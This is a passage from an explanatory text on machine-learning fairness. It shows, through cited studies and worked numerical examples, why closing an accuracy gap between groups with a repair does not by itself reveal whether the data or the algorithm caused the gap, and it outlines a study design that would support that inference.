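Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Balancing the data by hair colour and perceived gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, so the link between the two was probably reducing accuracy. But overall accuracy was 83.9%, so a large gap remained. To look for its cause, they returned to the original data and added a training penalty that discouraged different predictions for men and women with the same hair colour. The difference in error rates between the sexes fell from 0.243 to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy dropped to 14.6%. They take this as a sign that some other attribute also affects the predictions, which is plausible, though they did not identify one. If they had reported only the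 difference in error rates, the penalty would have looked like a nearly perfect repair.

### Gaps that the best predictor would have

Suppose that the recorded variables divide patients into straightforward cases, with a 5% risk of disease, and borderline cases, with a 40% risk. The most accurate prediction for both is "healthy", which is wrong for 5% of the straightforward cases and 40% of the borderline ones. If 90% of group A and 50% of group B are straightforward, the error rates are:

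error in group A = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

error in group B = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

The gap is 14 points even though the model applies the best possible rule to everyone. This is an example of the unequal noise Chen and colleagues describe, so closing the gap requires either new variables or worse predictions for group A.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a difference between groups explains a gap. Developers choose a variable V, such as the type of case. They then weight everyone in the test data so that V has the same distribution as in one group, and calculate:

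unexplained difference = (performance in the group) − (weighted performance in the whole population)

In the example, weighting all patients to match group B's mix of cases gives an error of 22.5%, the same as in group B. The unexplained difference is zero, so the mix of cases accounts for the gap.

The right choice of V depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues show that, for a model that does not receive group membership as an input:

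- If the groups differ only in their inputs, and the same inputs carry the same risk for everyone, controlling for the inputs explains the gap.
- If they differ only in their base rates, and ill patients look alike in both groups, as do healthy ones, controlling for the true outcome explains it.

If the groups differ in how inputs relate to outcomes, neither control is enough. In that case, controlling for predicted risk works, but only if the model is the best possible and uses group membership.

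Pfohl and colleagues applied these checks to census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The recorded variables explained more of the performance differences when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity as an input also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. Both results suggest that the recorded variables relate to insurance enrolment differently in different groups.

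A gap that has been explained may still be avoidable. A model that classifies everyone in the made-up example as ill has an error of 91.5% in group A and 77.5% in group B. Weighting by type of case accounts for this gap too, even though the model is very poor. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate poor fit from differences in the population. Developers therefore also need evidence that the model is close to the best achievable for each group, such as finding that neither more data nor a more flexible model improves it.

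### When several repairs work

Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, show that the learning algorithm can widen a gap even when the groups are the same size and group membership says nothing about the label. They first train a separate model on each group and measure the difference in accuracy. Then they train one model on both groups and measure the difference again:

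amplification = (gap after training together) / (gap after training separately)

Amplification is the gap between groups with a shared model divided by the gap with separate models, so gaps of 12 and 10 points give an amplification of 1.2. Bell and Sagun used a collection of small photographs to create groups that differed in difficulty. In an easy group, the model might have to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and in a hard one, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Over 30 such tasks, amplification was 1.19 (±0.12) for the network ResNet-18 and 0.84 (±0.04) for LeNet, a simpler network. The data were the same, so the choice of network caused the difference. But the simpler networks had poor accuracy overall, so LeNet may have had smaller gaps partly because it did badly on every group.

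Bell and Sagun also trained a model to recognise everyday objects in photographs from households around the world, with equal numbers of photographs from four income groups. The poorest households' disadvantage relative to each other group was larger when one model was trained on all four groups than when each group had its own model. The gaps between the richest households and the two middle groups were slightly smaller. This is weaker evidence that the algorithm was responsible, because the researchers did not have enough photographs to match the kinds of objects across income groups. The model also used layers from a network already trained on other photographs, and those may have favoured richer households.

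Their experiment with face photographs had better controls, since they matched the number of images and the ages across racial groups. A model that estimated age did worst on people labelled as Black. The gap was larger with a shared model than with separate ones for all but one of the other groups.

The researchers then tried two repairs. Adding photographs of Black people until that group was about 1.6 times the size of each of the others reduced the gaps. Doubling the chance of sampling the existing photographs of Black people reduced them less. The original training set contained equal numbers from every group, so the improvement from adding data does not show that Black people had been underrepresented.

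A repair can narrow a gap without changing which examples the model sees. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, the researchers gave trained income-prediction models one more pass through the same data, ordered so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This narrowed the gap in error rates between the sexes about as much as established fairness methods did. The length of training can also matter. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports that the smaller a minority group was, the longer an image classifier took to reach 90% accuracy on that group's training examples.

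Later theory supports the finding that balanced data can produce amplified gaps. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the gaps in a simplified linear model, which simulations confirmed. Bell and Sagun are two of its four authors, so this is not an independent replication. Models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, and longer training increased the amplification. Smaller models generally reduced the gap. In Bell and Sagun's earlier experiments, however, amplification peaked early in training and was lower in wider networks, so the theory does not yet predict how a given neural network will behave.

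Training one model on all groups can also hide a fault in the data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Performance differed clearly between the colours when each had its own model. The gap was much smaller with a shared model, because it could learn from the cleaner red digits how to read the green ones. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how faulty one group's data is.

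Because data and algorithm interact, their contributions may not add up to the size of the gap. Here is a made-up example:

| Gap | Original data | More data from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Different algorithm | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Adding data and changing the algorithm each shrink the gap from 0.12 to 0.02 when done alone. Developers who tried only one of these repairs would attribute most of the gap to whatever they had changed. Those who added data would be right that, with the original algorithm, more data from group B makes the gap smaller, and this may be all they need to know to fix it. But they could not conclude that group B had less data than group A, or that the algorithm did not also contribute to the gap.

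### A design that would support the inference

A study that wanted to identify a cause could proceed as follows:

1. Before retraining, write down the suspected cause, the groups, the performance measure and the smallest change that would matter. This prevents researchers from picking whichever group or measure happens to improve.
2. Train several models on the original data with different seeds, and use the spread of the gap to decide how many runs to do.
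3. Make the change and retrain. For comparison, retrain after random removals of the same size, and after random removals that also match the group and label of the removed examples. If the change adds data, add the same number of ordinary examples instead.
4. Repeat the original and changed versions with at least one other learning algorithm.
5. Choose settings for every version in the same way, then test all the models on fresh data from the people the model will serve. If the test data share the faults of the training data, such as biased labels, a repair can look useless or even harmful.
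6. Report the results for every group, with separate error bars for the seeds and the test sample.
7. Plant known faults in data that is otherwise as clean as possible, and check that the method identifies the right one.

The last step should include faults other than the suspected one. In this made-up example, researchers plant either a shortage of data or wrong labels in group B, then try both repairs each time:

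| Planted fault | Fall in the gap after adding data | Fall in the gap after correcting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of data | 8 points | 0 points |
| Wrong labels | 1 point | 7 points |

Each repair works much better on the fault it is meant for than on the other, so comparing the repairs can distinguish the two faults. If adding data closed the gap in both rows, its success on the real data would be weak evidence of which fault was present. Yao and Liu planted three kinds of fault in the Adult data but applied only the repair that suited each one, so their results don't show whether a repair would also work on the other faults.

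Planted faults should also resemble the real problem in size and setting. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, the wrong labels did significant harm in chest X-rays but not in skin or retinal images, so a method that passes this test on one kind of image may fail on another.
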